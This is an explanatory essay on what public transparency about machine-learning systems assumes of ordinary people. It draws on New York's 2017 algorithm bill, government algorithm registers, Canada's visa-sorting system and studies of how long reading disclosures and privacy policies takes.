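# What machine-learning transparency assumes about the public: access, time, expertise and action

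## What calls for transparency ask of the public

Machine-learning systems find patterns in past records and apply them to new cases. Governments and companies use them to help decide who gets a job interview, a school place or a loan. People who worry about errors and discrimination in these systems often call for public transparency, meaning that the organisation that runs a system should make information about it available to anyone, not just to a regulator or a contracted auditor. It might publish source code, training data, an audit summary, a notice on an application form or an entry in a public list. Each of these is a disclosure, and the organisation that issues it is the discloser.

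Disclosure is usually meant to make the discloser treat people better once outsiders can see what it does. Getting from publication to better treatment takes work, and calls for transparency tend to leave that work to "the public". Most of the public has no training in statistics or machine learning.

### A bill to publish the city's code

On 24 August 2017 James Vacca, chair of the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced Int. 1696, a bill that would have added 71 words to the city's open data law, according to Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*. An agency that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people would have had to publish the source code and let users submit data to the system and get the results back. Agencies would have had four months to comply. Education Week (2017) reported that most of the public discussion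 concerned policing and the courts, but the bill's wording covered any city agency that used algorithms for any of the three purposes.

*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history of the bill and its aftermath from the AI Now Institute, a research group, reports that Vacca complained of being unable to answer constituents' questions about the outcomes that city systems produced. Vacca had heard that a computer decided who got public housing, and asked at the committee's October hearing, "How does somebody get an apartment in public housing?"

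Consider a tenant whom the housing system has placed far from her family and her doctor, and who suspects that it treats people of her background worse than others. For the bill to help her, she would have had to:

1. learn that an automated system had played a part in the decision, and which agency ran it;
2. find the published code, or the page for submitting data;
3. read the code, or else prepare records in a format that the system accepts and run them through it;
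4. work out from the results whether the system treats one group worse than another, and whether anything justifies the difference;
5. take the finding to someone with influence, such as the agency, a council member, a reporter or a lawyer;
6. get the agency to change the system.

The Council never tried this. Most members of the public who spoke at the hearing backed the bill, but city officials doubted that it was feasible and feared that published code would help people attack the city's systems or game them. During the negotiations, one draft would have required the mayor to list every automated decision system in use. The final version dropped that duty and all the other disclosure duties, including publication of the source code. On 11 December, the Council voted 47 to 0 to create a task force instead. Its brief, set out in New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated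 decision systems used by agencies* (2017), included recommending how to publish information that would let the public "meaningfully assess" how each system works, so the public was still expected to do the assessing.

The task force could not complete even the first item on the tenant's list, and a tenant working alone would probably not have done better. In April 2019, more than a year after the law took effect, the task force's chairs told the Council that the city did not plan to list the systems its agencies used, and that the task force had not reviewed any of them. AI Now then put together its own chart from press reports and public documents. The city later compiled a list of 16 systems across nine agencies, but task force members told The Markup (2022) that they suspected a severe undercount.

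Reading the code is harder still. Kagan tried it with a Linksys network device whose maker had agreed to publish source code after a lawsuit. The download was 277 megabytes, and apart from one file of instructions for building the software, nothing in it helped a human reader understand how the device worked. Kagan also describes a DNA-matching program used in thousands of criminal cases, whose code a federal judge released in 2017 after the news organisation ProPublica asked for it. The public learned the code's implications from a 60-page review by a master's student in computer science.

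The bill's supporters liked testing from outside because it looks easier. But *My notes of the NYCC Tech Committee meeting on the Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, by an attendee, abehmiel, records a research fellow from Cornell Tech as saying at the hearing that such testing usually takes thousands of queries. The notes are informal, and abehmiel warns of errors in them. Why one query reveals so little depends on what the tenant is looking for.

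A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most favoured group. If a system approves 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Equal selection rates give a ratio of 1. A ratio well below 1 is the usual numerical sign of an inequitable result, and New York City's later hiring-audit law uses this ratio. Readers cannot tell from the ratio what caused the gap or whether the discloser has a good reason for it.

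No single person's result contains this information. By submitting her own record, the tenant learns only her own outcome, which she already knew. Diakopoulos, in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, suggests a cleverer test in which someone submits two rows of data that differ only in one sensitive item, such as race, and compares the outcomes. This detects a system that uses race directly. It can miss one that scores the applicant's neighbourhood instead, because geography can stand in for race in a segregated city, as the NYCLU, the state's civil liberties union, told the Council. Such a system would return the same result for both rows and could still have an impact ratio of 0.6.

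The bill's summary, quoted in Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017), mentioned whole data sets, so a user could in principle have run hundreds of records and calculated the rates. But those records would have had to resemble the real applicants in each group, and the bill gave nobody a way to create them. According to abehmiel's notes, a witness from the Center for Information Technology Policy, a research centre at Princeton, similarly said that transparency about algorithms is impossible without transparency about data. The witness suggested that agencies publish statistical summaries and artificial records that protect privacy.

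### The case for publishing

The bill's supporters still had good reasons, some of them very old. One is that people who expect exposure will avoid at least the worst misconduct. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) credits this idea to the American judge Louis Brandeis, who said that sunlight is the best disinfectant. According to *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), American lawmakers have used compulsory disclosure since at least the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, including in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Disclosure is less restrictive than a ban or a technical standard, and it corrects a fault in markets, where sellers often know about risks that buyers cannot see.

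*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) cites Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) as the best illustration of the modern demand for algorithmic transparency. Diakopoulos, a journalism scholar, argues on democratic grounds that a government is legitimate only so far as it answers to its citizens, so they should not accept official forecasts and watch lists that no outsider can check. One example is the US Social Security Administration, whose models made its funds look sounder than better estimates did. In response to worries about trade secrets, Diakopoulos notes that carmakers publish crash-test results without publishing their engineering, and that a restaurant can display its inspection score without revealing its recipes.

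According to the NYCLU's testimony, programmers wrote more than 900 errors into the software that ran Colorado's public benefits. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of people, and the system wrongly refused Medicaid, the public health insurance, to cancer patients and pregnant women.

Agencies don't volunteer this kind of information either. In July 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked the New York police for records on predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The department expected to spend about $45 million on it over five years. Levinson-Waldman (2017), in *Testimony of the Brennan Center for Justice*, told the Council that the police refused the request in a one-page letter and then rejected an appeal. They released documents only after the centre sued in December, and still withheld the source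 code.

These cases are a strong argument against secrecy. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary residents will use what an agency publishes, because the people who investigated were academics, lawyers, reporters and a graduate student.

### Access, time, expertise and a response

The tenant's six tasks rest on four assumptions about the public. The first three are that people can find the relevant information (access), have the hours to deal with it (time) and understand it well enough to judge the system (expertise). The fourth is that people who learn that results are inequitable will act, for example by complaining, protesting, switching provider or voting differently (behavioural response). Advocates differ considerably in how openly they make these assumptions.

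Advocates focus most on access, usually by demanding that the agency release something. Levinson-Waldman's testimony is almost entirely about access. Advocates say less about how the public will learn that something is available. In July 2019, for example, the New York task force co-sponsored a community meeting at a library in Queens. The meeting was open to anyone, but it wasn't listed on the task force's website and was advertised only at the library and on a council member's Twitter account. Richardson reports that few people attended.

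Advocates seldom mention time. Levinson-Waldman does acknowledge what access requires of professionals, saying that journalists and groups like the Brennan Center spend significant resources on prising information out of the police. A footnote to the same testimony quotes a newspaper column's call for predictive policing to be "carefully overseen by vigilant citizens themselves". The quotation gives no indication of how much time this would take or which citizens would do it.

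Supporters of openness differ in how much expertise they assume the public has. Diakopoulos thinks complete source code is "overkill" in most cases and prefers totals and test results. He names journalists and policy experts as the people who might run tests on a government system, so he assumes expertise only of readers who could plausibly have it. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who testified on the bill and later sat on the task force, also distinguishes releasing source code from achieving transparency. Columbia Journalism Review thought the bill would mainly benefit reporters. The NYCLU, by contrast, wrote that algorithms work best when "stakeholders" have enough information to spot problems in their design, and it asked for the public to be able to test them. It did not say which stakeholders can read code, so its assumption about expertise stays implicit. Kagan objected to this gap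 in the bill, which would have left the people affected by an algorithm to decipher it. According to abehmiel, a data scientist from New York University said at the hearing that open code can be quite understandable, though a graduate student had told the committee that most people would not follow it.

Advocates rely on behavioural response more than on any other assumption, and describe it least. Vacca argued that algorithms which decide what services people get should be democratically accountable, which requires voters or their representatives to act on what they learn. Levinson-Waldman wanted affected communities to have a chance to make their concerns known. Diakopoulos mentions boycotts as one way to influence private companies. These hopes are reasonable, but neither the NYCLU nor the Brennan Center estimated in its testimony how many residents would complain, or explained why an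 agency that had just fought a records request in court would yield to those complaints. Whoever designs the disclosure needs a theory of public behaviour, even if four pages of testimony for a bill do not.

### The action cycle

The most useful theory available comes from research on disclosure in general. Weil, Graham and Fung, who studied disclosure rules in areas such as food, pollution and finance, describe a two-part "action cycle" that a disclosure must complete to be effective.

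People must first see the new information, understand it, and use it in a choice they are already making. The company or agency that disclosed it must then notice that people are behaving differently and respond in a way that serves the purpose of the rule. Weil and colleagues give the example of calorie counts on menus. A diner has to spot the number, understand that it is high and order something else. The restaurant then has to notice the change in its sales, connect it with the calorie counts and add lighter dishes to the menu. If it attributes the change to something else, such as the weather, only the diners who switched benefit.

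Because each step depends on the one before, losses multiply. In an invented example, a system has treated 1,000 people unfairly. One in five finds the disclosure, half of those read it, half of the readers understand it, and one in five of those complains, which makes ten complaints. If the discloser rewrote the text so that every reader understood it, there would be twenty. If nobody found the disclosure, there would be none, however good the writing. The number of complaints makes no difference if the discloser has assigned nobody to read them.

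Weil and colleagues list ways that both halves can fail. Users may not understand the information or care about it, they may have no alternative to choose, or they may react in a way that the rule's authors did not intend. The discloser may misread the reaction, or understand it and do nothing. It may also improve the published number while neglecting what that number measures. For example, hospitals that had to report some aspects of patient safety had reason to let unreported risks grow and to turn away the sickest patients. A discloser could improve an impact ratio in a similar way. In the example above, it could cut approvals in the favoured group from 50 to 30. The ratio would rise from 0.6 to a perfect 1, but twenty fewer people would be approved and no one in the other group would gain anything.

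Disclosure can have an effect even when most users do not act on it themselves. Third parties can do part of the users' work by turning a complicated record into a ranking or a news story, or by pressing a case through politics. Ten complaints may be enough if one comes from a newspaper, though third parties also have their own agendas. Some disclosers also change their behavior before any user responds. Certain chemical companies that had to report their toxic emissions began cutting them before the public or the press reacted, and studies of drinking-water rules found similar early changes by water agencies. If a step fails, disclosure therefore loses whatever effect it would have had through users, but a discloser who expects users to read the information may still change. It is unclear how long such changes last once it becomes clear that nobody is looking.

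The New York bill, Int. 1696, fits the cycle badly. Weil and colleagues distinguish "targeted" transparency, in which government compels disclosure in a standard format to reduce a specific risk, from broad right-to-know laws, which treat opening up records as an end in itself. The bill aimed to reduce a specific risk but was designed like a right-to-know law. It set no format and named no choice that the code was supposed to inform. The tenant also cannot take her application to a rival housing authority, so the agency would have had no sales figures to watch and could only have noticed complaints.

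Weil and colleagues think better design, such as clearer labels or a more suitable measure, can often fix a broken cycle. They add that government should look for another tool where no agreed measure exists or the risk is too hard to communicate. Ananny and Crawford are more sceptical of the whole approach. They argue that the ideal of transparency assumes that seeing a system gives people knowledge of it, and that this knowledge gives them control. One of their ten objections is that the ideal places a tremendous burden on individuals, who must seek out information about a system, interpret it and decide what it means. The ideal also assumes what they call "a persistent fiction", something like a perfect market in which systems are equally visible and easy to compare, and people reason well, have ways to debate what they find and have freely agreed to take part.

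The argument is conceptual. It identifies who must do the work that transparency requires but doesn't measure how many people fail to do it, which a designer still needs to know. The argument is also weaker if reporters or researchers are expected to read the disclosures, because they would then do most of the work for individuals. Another of Ananny and Crawford's objections would still apply, because it concerns the organisations that disclose. Exposure works by shaming them, which is effective only if public opinion can hurt them. Ananny and Crawford cite data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, as an industry that has so far withstood calls for openness.

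### Which purposes need lay readers

Whether the four assumptions matter depends on the disclosure's purpose. Loi and Spielkamp, writing about AI in public administration, distinguish four purposes, some of which depend on lay readers more than others.

| Purpose | Must lay people read it? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring misconduct | No, if the discloser expects that someone competent will | The discloser fears a penalty, if only to its reputation |
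| Gathering opinion | Sometimes; experts can find many technical faults alone | The discloser takes comments and uses them |
| Informed choice | Yes, everyone who has to choose | People have a real alternative |
| Informed public debate | Yes, or they must at least be able to | A public body owes them an answer |

Loi and Spielkamp are fairly doubtful about the first three. Deterrence through the general public may work only in the few cases that catch the media's attention, which gives everyone else a weak incentive to behave. Steadier deterrence would need what Kemper and Kolkman call a critical audience, people able and motivated to question a system and press for answers. A small group of chosen experts may often be enough to find faults. Informed choice is the least promising, because ordinary people can judge little about a technology beyond whether it is usable and pleasant, and public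 bodies seldom offer them a choice.

Loi and Spielkamp justify the fourth purpose differently, arguing that if democratic self-government is valuable in itself, citizens are entitled to hold public authorities to account even if they never do so or nothing improves as a result. Evidence that few people read disclosures does not undermine this justification. They admit that some will find it unpersuasive if the public lacks the interest or skill for the debates that transparency is meant to allow.

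Their argument lets the designer drop two assumptions, that people will find the time and that they will act, because people keep an entitlement even if they never use it. The assumptions about access and expertise are harder to drop, because a citizen who asks and receives 277 megabytes of code has not had a useful answer. The argument also applies only to bodies that owe citizens an account of themselves. Diakopoulos notes that companies have no such mandate, so a private employer that publishes figures on its hiring software has to justify doing so by one of the other three purposes, all of which depend on what somebody does with the figures.

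## Checking whether people can find the relevant information

The New York tenant could lack access to the relevant information in four ways. She might not know that a system had handled her application. The agency might have published nothing about the system. If it had published something, she might not find it, or the published information might not include the figures that would reveal an inequitable result. Each failure needs a different remedy, so a designer should check for them separately and in that order.

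### Do people know that a system is in use?

In July 2020, polling by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, found that 38% of the British public did not know that algorithms supported decisions using personal data. The figure is now dated, because the poll came before that summer's row over an algorithm that graded school exams and more than two years before ChatGPT.

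Newer surveys find that most people at least know the terms. KPMG's *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025), a survey of 1,006 Dutch people by the consulting firm, found that 84% knew the term "algorithm" in December 2024, up from 71% a year earlier. KPMG's *AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025) found that 89% knew the term "AI" in October 2025, including 98% of people with a higher education, but only 61% of those with just a basic education and 66% of those aged 65 to 75. An agency that discloses how it checks pension claims is therefore writing for one of the groups least likely to know the term "AI".

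These results don't update the British figure, because people can know the word without knowing that anyone applies the technology to them. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study by the research company BritainThinks with CDEI, shows how large that gap can be. Many participants had never heard the word "algorithm". Once the researchers had defined computer-assisted decision-making, some offered supermarket self-checkouts as an example. Apart from a few who remembered the exam grades, almost none knew that public bodies used algorithms. The study was small and is now five years old, so it is better evidence of the kinds of confusion people have than of how common they are today.

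However much the tenant knows about such systems in general, she also needs to know that one played a part in this decision, and only the agency can reliably tell her.

### Has anyone published anything?

Governments usually publish information about many systems at once in an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems a government body uses, with a description of each. The British and Dutch registers are growing, but both have gaps that are hard for readers to see.

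The UK's register consists of records that public bodies write to a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments on 6 February 2024, with exceptions for sensitive information. The register held just over 70 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and 125 by April 2026, according to an article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Designing transparency for government AI*. *Designing transparency for government AI* also reports that the government kept a promise to publish records for all of its departments' relevant tools by the end of 2025. The promise covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it left out the public bodies attached to them.

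Local services are mostly missing from the register. In June 2026 the search filter on its web page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations. Nine were councils, although England alone has more than 300, and two entries were for police forces. A British tenant in the same position as the New York tenant would deal with a council or a housing association, and would probably find nothing about it in the register.

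The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. Coverage still depends heavily on where someone lives. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Maastricht had joined the register but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. A resident of Maastricht can't tell from the register whether the city uses no algorithms or hasn't described them yet.

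Nobody knows how many entries the register should have. When members of parliament asked in 2023 how many high-risk algorithms central government used, the responsible minister replied that there was no overview yet and that filling the register should provide one, according to the lower house's record, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024) reports a December 2024 estimate by campaigners that the register held only 2% of impactful government algorithms. The register had 675 entries a few weeks later, which would imply a total of up to about 34,000. The estimate is a rough guess by people who want more disclosure, and checking it would require a complete list, which the government meant the register to become.

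Counts from single agencies are more reliable. In June 2025 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the tax office had identified 84 impactful algorithms and dealt with 39 of them, which produced 35 entries. Customs had identified 48 and published them all. An agency can evidently publish every algorithm it has identified, though the tax office still had 45 to deal with.

The Dutch government has so far relied on persuasion to get algorithms registered. In September 2025 the Ministerie van BZK (2025), the interior ministry, told parliament that it did not yet consider a legal duty to register appropriate. It had asked the government's own auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries. Two months later, Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, reported that it had requested impact assessments from the ten largest Dutch municipalities under freedom-of-information law,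 and that all but two missed the legal deadline for a decision. Most of the algorithms it found were meant to detect rule-breaking, so the residents with most at stake were people under suspicion.

These registers don't cover private companies. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* that there is only a limited public overview of which AI systems exist for recruitment and which organisations use them. A job applicant who wants to know which system screened her CV has no complete list to consult.

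### Can people find it?

Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to post a statement about their use of AI, but each posts it on its own website, where it can be hard to find. Researchers led from the University of Sydney searched for the statements, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises the results. Very few statements had the clear, direct link that the government recommends. The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might have covered. The agency in charge considered those 30 exempt, but a member of the public would have had trouble knowing that. The researchers recommended an explicit list of who must publish and one central location for the statements.

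Putting information in a central location helps people find it only if they know the location exists. In KPMG's 2024 survey, 15% of Dutch respondents said they knew of the government's algorithm register, up from 9% in 2023. Both figures may be too high, because respondents can easily say they know of the register when they don't.

Visitor numbers are a stricter test. The Dutch minister told parliament in July 2023 that just over 10,000 people had visited the register since its launch in December 2022, or about 400 a week. If 9% of Dutch adults, more than a million people, really knew of the register that year, about one in a hundred of them had visited it. The share among ordinary residents was probably lower, because some visitors will have been civil servants, journalists and researchers. The count left out separate registers run by Amsterdam and the national benefits agency, and the national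 register has grown more than tenfold since then. In the UK, the team behind the records was still planning in May 2025 to assess whether they achieved their original purpose, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

Once people reach a register, they have to find the right entry. For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a user study for the Dutch interior ministry, a researcher interviewed 50 people by video call in May and June 2023 and watched them click through the site. Twenty-seven thought the site worked well, but many could not find the page listing all the algorithms until the researcher helped them. A search for "parkeren" (Dutch for "to park") returned nothing, while the stem "parkeer" returned results. The study also notes that people with a problem often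 know which organisation they are dealing with but not the name of its algorithm.

The developers may well have fixed the search since. The choice of participants is a bigger worry, because only four of the 43 interviews were with people chosen as ordinary citizens. The others included regulators, academics, campaigners, officials and businesspeople. If many of these participants needed help to find the list, a tenant with a refusal letter would probably fare worse. She would also have to discover the site herself, whereas the researcher had asked the participants to look at it.

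### Does it contain what is needed to see an inequitable result?

If the tenant finds the entry, she still needs the selection rate for each group to see whether the system treats her group worse. Descriptions of systems rarely include these rates.

The templates explain part of the gap. The UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) describes the original British version, whose detailed tier had five categories: who is responsible for the tool, what it does, how people oversee its decisions, what data it uses, and its risks and impact assessments. An agency could have mentioned results by group under the last category, but none of the five was specifically for them. In the Netherlands, members of parliament asked whether the register should reveal, for example, that nationality affects risk scores for visa applicants. The minister agreed that the register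 should show what data algorithms use, and pointed to its field for this. A reader could learn from that field that an algorithm uses nationality, but not how many people of each nationality get a visa.

Often the discloser doesn't have the figures either. A housing form may not ask about ethnicity, and some applicants leave the question blank when it does. European data protection law puts extra restrictions on handling data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a cautious legal department may decide to collect none. This protects people from misuse of the data, but it also hides discrimination against them. The discloser also has a self-interested reason not to look for gaps between groups, since publishing one invites complaints and lawsuits.

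Data that an organisation does hold can still be risky to release. If four members of a small minority applied for housing in one district and the agency refused all four, neighbours could work out each applicant's result from a table showing 0 approvals out of 4. Combining data from several districts or years usually solves this but hides local differences.

None of this requires anyone to publish individual records. A reader can calculate the impact ratio for two groups from four numbers: how many people in each group applied, and how many the agency approved. If the discloser has not collected the data, it should say so in the entry. Otherwise a reader may take the missing figures to mean that someone checked and found no problem.

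Publishing more data does not help if these numbers are missing. Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. The Commission publishes these records in its Transparency Database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies, and that the platforms had only partly followed the database's intended structure.

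Even with cleaner records, people could not tell whether platforms treat groups fairly. Someone who suspects that a platform removes posts by one ethnic group more often than others could read all 353 million records and still not know. The law requires platforms to leave out personal data, so a reader can't sort the records by group. The database also covers only the posts that platforms acted against, and nobody can calculate a removal rate without the total number of posts each group published. The database is still useful to researchers who want to compare how platforms enforce their rules.

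### What Canada published and what visa applicants asked

Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications is a useful case because the government has published a lot about it. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some. Officers make the final decision on every application, and only they can refuse one. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's documents with what applicants told each other on Reddit.

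The main document is an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard questionnaire that Canadian agencies complete for automated systems. It has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require a long answer, and another 41 about ways to reduce the risk. The government also published a technical review by the National Research Council, which praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions, so an expert who has the tree can see how it reaches a decision. Neither document let applicants see this. The assessment also describes bias tests, audit trails and logs of changes, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public.

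The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. One person wrote that officers had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a stopover of about four hours. Others compared waiting times after the official estimate rose from around 210 days to more than 390. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with family, and how large a bank balance to show.

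| What applicants tried to work out | What the official documents offered |
|---|---|
| How much money or property is enough | Little detail on which features of an application the system uses |
| How long they would wait | Little on how the sorting affects processing |
| Whether nationality or an existing US visa matters | Bias testing by gender, with no substantial treatment of nationality |
| How to plan a job, a birth or a family visit around the delay | A rating of "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms |

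Das and colleagues conclude that the system's supervisors can interpret it but the people whose applications it sorts cannot. Applicants pool anecdotes instead, which helps those with common circumstances more than those with unusual ones. This practice may also encourage people to tailor their applications to rumours, which would give officers more to verify and cause further delays.

Better disclosure about the algorithm would not have answered all of these questions. Officers decide whom to refuse, and according to the assessment they don't know the sorting rules, so a question about bank balances is mostly about officers' judgement. The evidence is also limited, because only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, fell into the three topics specific to these visas, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. Their posts also can't show how many people had looked for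 the assessment. Still, the comparison shows that an agency can complete a long official questionnaire and leave out most of what applicants want to know.

### Notice, register or both

A designer can tell people about a system when it affects them, list it in a central register, or do both. A notice in the decision letter reaches the tenant without any effort from her, but it can hold very little information, and a reporter who has applied for nothing never receives one. A register has room for the group figures and lets outsiders compare agencies, but it doesn't help people who don't know it exists.

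BritainThinks asked members of the public to work through this choice in April and May 2021. It recruited 36 people, 32 of whom finished, and aimed for a diverse group rather than a representative one. Participants spent more than five hours over several weeks on three examples: parking, recruitment and policing. They gave their first reactions, then compared kinds of information and ways of presenting it, and finally designed prototype disclosures with the researchers.

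Participants wanted everything to be public but did not expect to read it. A woman over 65 had no particular interest in how an algorithm worked, but still wrote that "the fullest information must be readily available". Most thought they would look only if something went wrong, and expected journalists and researchers to check the rest. So they divided the information into two tiers. The first is a short, direct message to the people affected, explaining what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it and how to ask a question, including offline. The second is a full record that anyone can look up. They were content with the full record alone for uses with little risk or impact, but for more serious uses they also wanted the message, before or when someone encounters the algorithm.

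This is good evidence of what people think is reasonable after several hours of paid discussion, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a letter on a busy morning. Shoppers, for example, often overlook notices about personalised pricing. The participants ranked risks seventh and impact eighth among ten kinds of information for the full record, and results by group did not appear as a separate kind. A designer who publishes only what lay people ask for will therefore probably omit the figures needed to detect unfairness.

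Both tiers seem justified in the tenant's case. Her letter might read: "A computer program ranked your application by housing need. A member of staff made the final decision. To ask about this, call the number below or look up record 27 in the city's register." The record would hold the approvals and applications for each group. Because the letter gives the record's number, she would not need to guess what the city calls its program.

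The register also needs a list of the bodies that must publish, and a "none in use" entry from each body that has nothing to describe. Without these, readers can't tell whether a body that has published nothing is exempt or negligent. New York City's missing hiring audits present the same problem.

### Testing with real users

A test of whether people can find the relevant information should start with only what an affected person would have. The tester recruits people who have recently received the kind of decision in question, including some who rarely use the internet. Each gets a realistic decision letter and a plain task, such as finding out whether a computer played a part in the decision and whether it approves some groups less often than others. The tester does not give them the address of the register. The tester then records how many notice that a system was involved, how many reach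 the right entry without help, what words they search for and where they give up.

A useful test would include one system that the agency uses but that is deliberately absent from the register. If participants conclude that the agency doesn't use it, the register is misleading them, and clarifying what it covers should come before any work on the search box.

A handful of participants is enough to expose faults like the failed search for "parkeren", but estimating a success rate takes more. If 20 of 50 people find the entry, the true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 54%, so a rise of five points in the next round would not be good evidence of improvement. After launch, the agency can collect data from many more people by counting how many letters it sends, how many people follow the link and which searches return nothing.

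The content needs its own check, preferably before the register has many entries. When its register held only two algorithms, Justid, a Dutch justice agency, commissioned Open State Foundation (2023) to study what citizens and experts needed to know. To check the information on inequitable results more quickly, an agency can give the finished entry to a statistician who has never seen the system and ask for the impact ratio. If the statistician can't calculate it, the tenant can't either.

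## Estimating the time that reading takes

Even if the tenant finds the register entry and it contains the figures for each group, she still needs time to read it. The designer can estimate how much before publishing anything, by dividing the disclosure's word count by a normal reading speed and multiplying the result by the number of such documents one person encounters.

### A short notice and a system card

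*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) uses a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is typical of people with a high-school education. At that speed, the tenant could read the 34-word notice suggested earlier for her decision letter in about eight seconds. If twenty public bodies each sent her one such notice a year, reading them all would take her less than three minutes a year.

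A system card, the report on safety and capabilities that an AI company issues with a new model, is far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, contains about 580,000 characters, or roughly 90,000 words, and would take six hours to read once. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. If those two were as long as the first, anyone trying to keep up with this one company would have had 18 hours of reading in under seven weeks. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards as they appear, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that at 319 pages you have to skip over various things.

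| Document | Words | Time at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the tenant's letter | 34 | 8 seconds |
| Shortest privacy policy that McDonald and Cranor measured | 144 | 35 seconds |
| Executive summary of the June system card | about 800 | 3 minutes |
| Typical privacy policy in the same study | 2,514 | 10 minutes |
| The whole system card | about 90,000 | 6 hours |

These times are minimums, because getting an answer from a text takes longer than reading it. McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six privacy policies and asked five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. After they removed 44 outliers, the median time per policy ranged from 18 to 26 minutes. One policy had only 928 words, which take less than four minutes to read, yet the median participant needed at least 18 minutes. Halving the length of a disclosure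 may therefore save readers much less than half their time. Designers can use the formula to rule out documents that would take too long to read, but they have to test the rest by timing people as they answer a real question.

### The yearly cost of reading privacy policies

Total reading time usually depends more on the number of documents than on the length of each one. McDonald and Cranor estimated how long Americans would spend if, once a year, they read the privacy policy of every website they visited. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites and calculated that each policy would take about ten minutes to read. To estimate the number of sites, they used figures from the research company Nielsen for March 2008, when the average user visited 119 sites at home and 66 at work, with some overlap. They multiplied the monthly figures by twelve and cut the results by between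 a quarter and a third to allow for repeat visits, which left 1,462 sites a year.

Reading the policies at ten minutes each would take 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. People then spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. The plausible range for reading time was 181 to 304 hours a year. The paper's closing discussion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its calculation. Skimming each policy for one basic fact would still take 154 hours a year.

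McDonald and Cranor also put the national cost at $781 billion a year, but this figure is much less reliable than their estimate of the hours. They valued an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage and an hour at work at twice the wage, so the third of the sites that people visited at work accounts for almost four-fifths of the cost. The weakest input to the estimate of hours is the number of sites, which nobody had measured over a whole year. Even if the true number were half as large, people would need more than two hours a week. McDonald and Cranor also left out the time needed to compare one site's policy with another's, which they thought might double the total.

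Nine years later, Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, still quoted the estimate of 244 hours, along with Cranor's remark that even she, who studies privacy policies for a living, doesn't spend that long on them. Both inputs to the estimate are now out of date. An experiment described below used a privacy policy of about 8,000 words, more than three times the typical length in 2008. If most policies were now that long, reading those of the same 1,462 sites would take about 780 hours.

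### How long people actually spend

Almost nobody does this reading, so the designer also needs to know how much time people actually spend on it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. According to Sovern, a contributor to a consumer law blog, the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. The terms of service allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child.

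A "quick join" button let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although it would have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Of all participants, 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses about data sharing and the child. Those who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed. York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) summarises a later version of the experiment, in which 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted terms that included giving up a kidney.

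Students signing up for a website as part of a study have little at stake, and may assume that a university would not enforce a term requiring them to give up their children. But offering money doesn't seem to get many people to read the terms either. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), two American law professors, describe a software site that hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence agreement for a user who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

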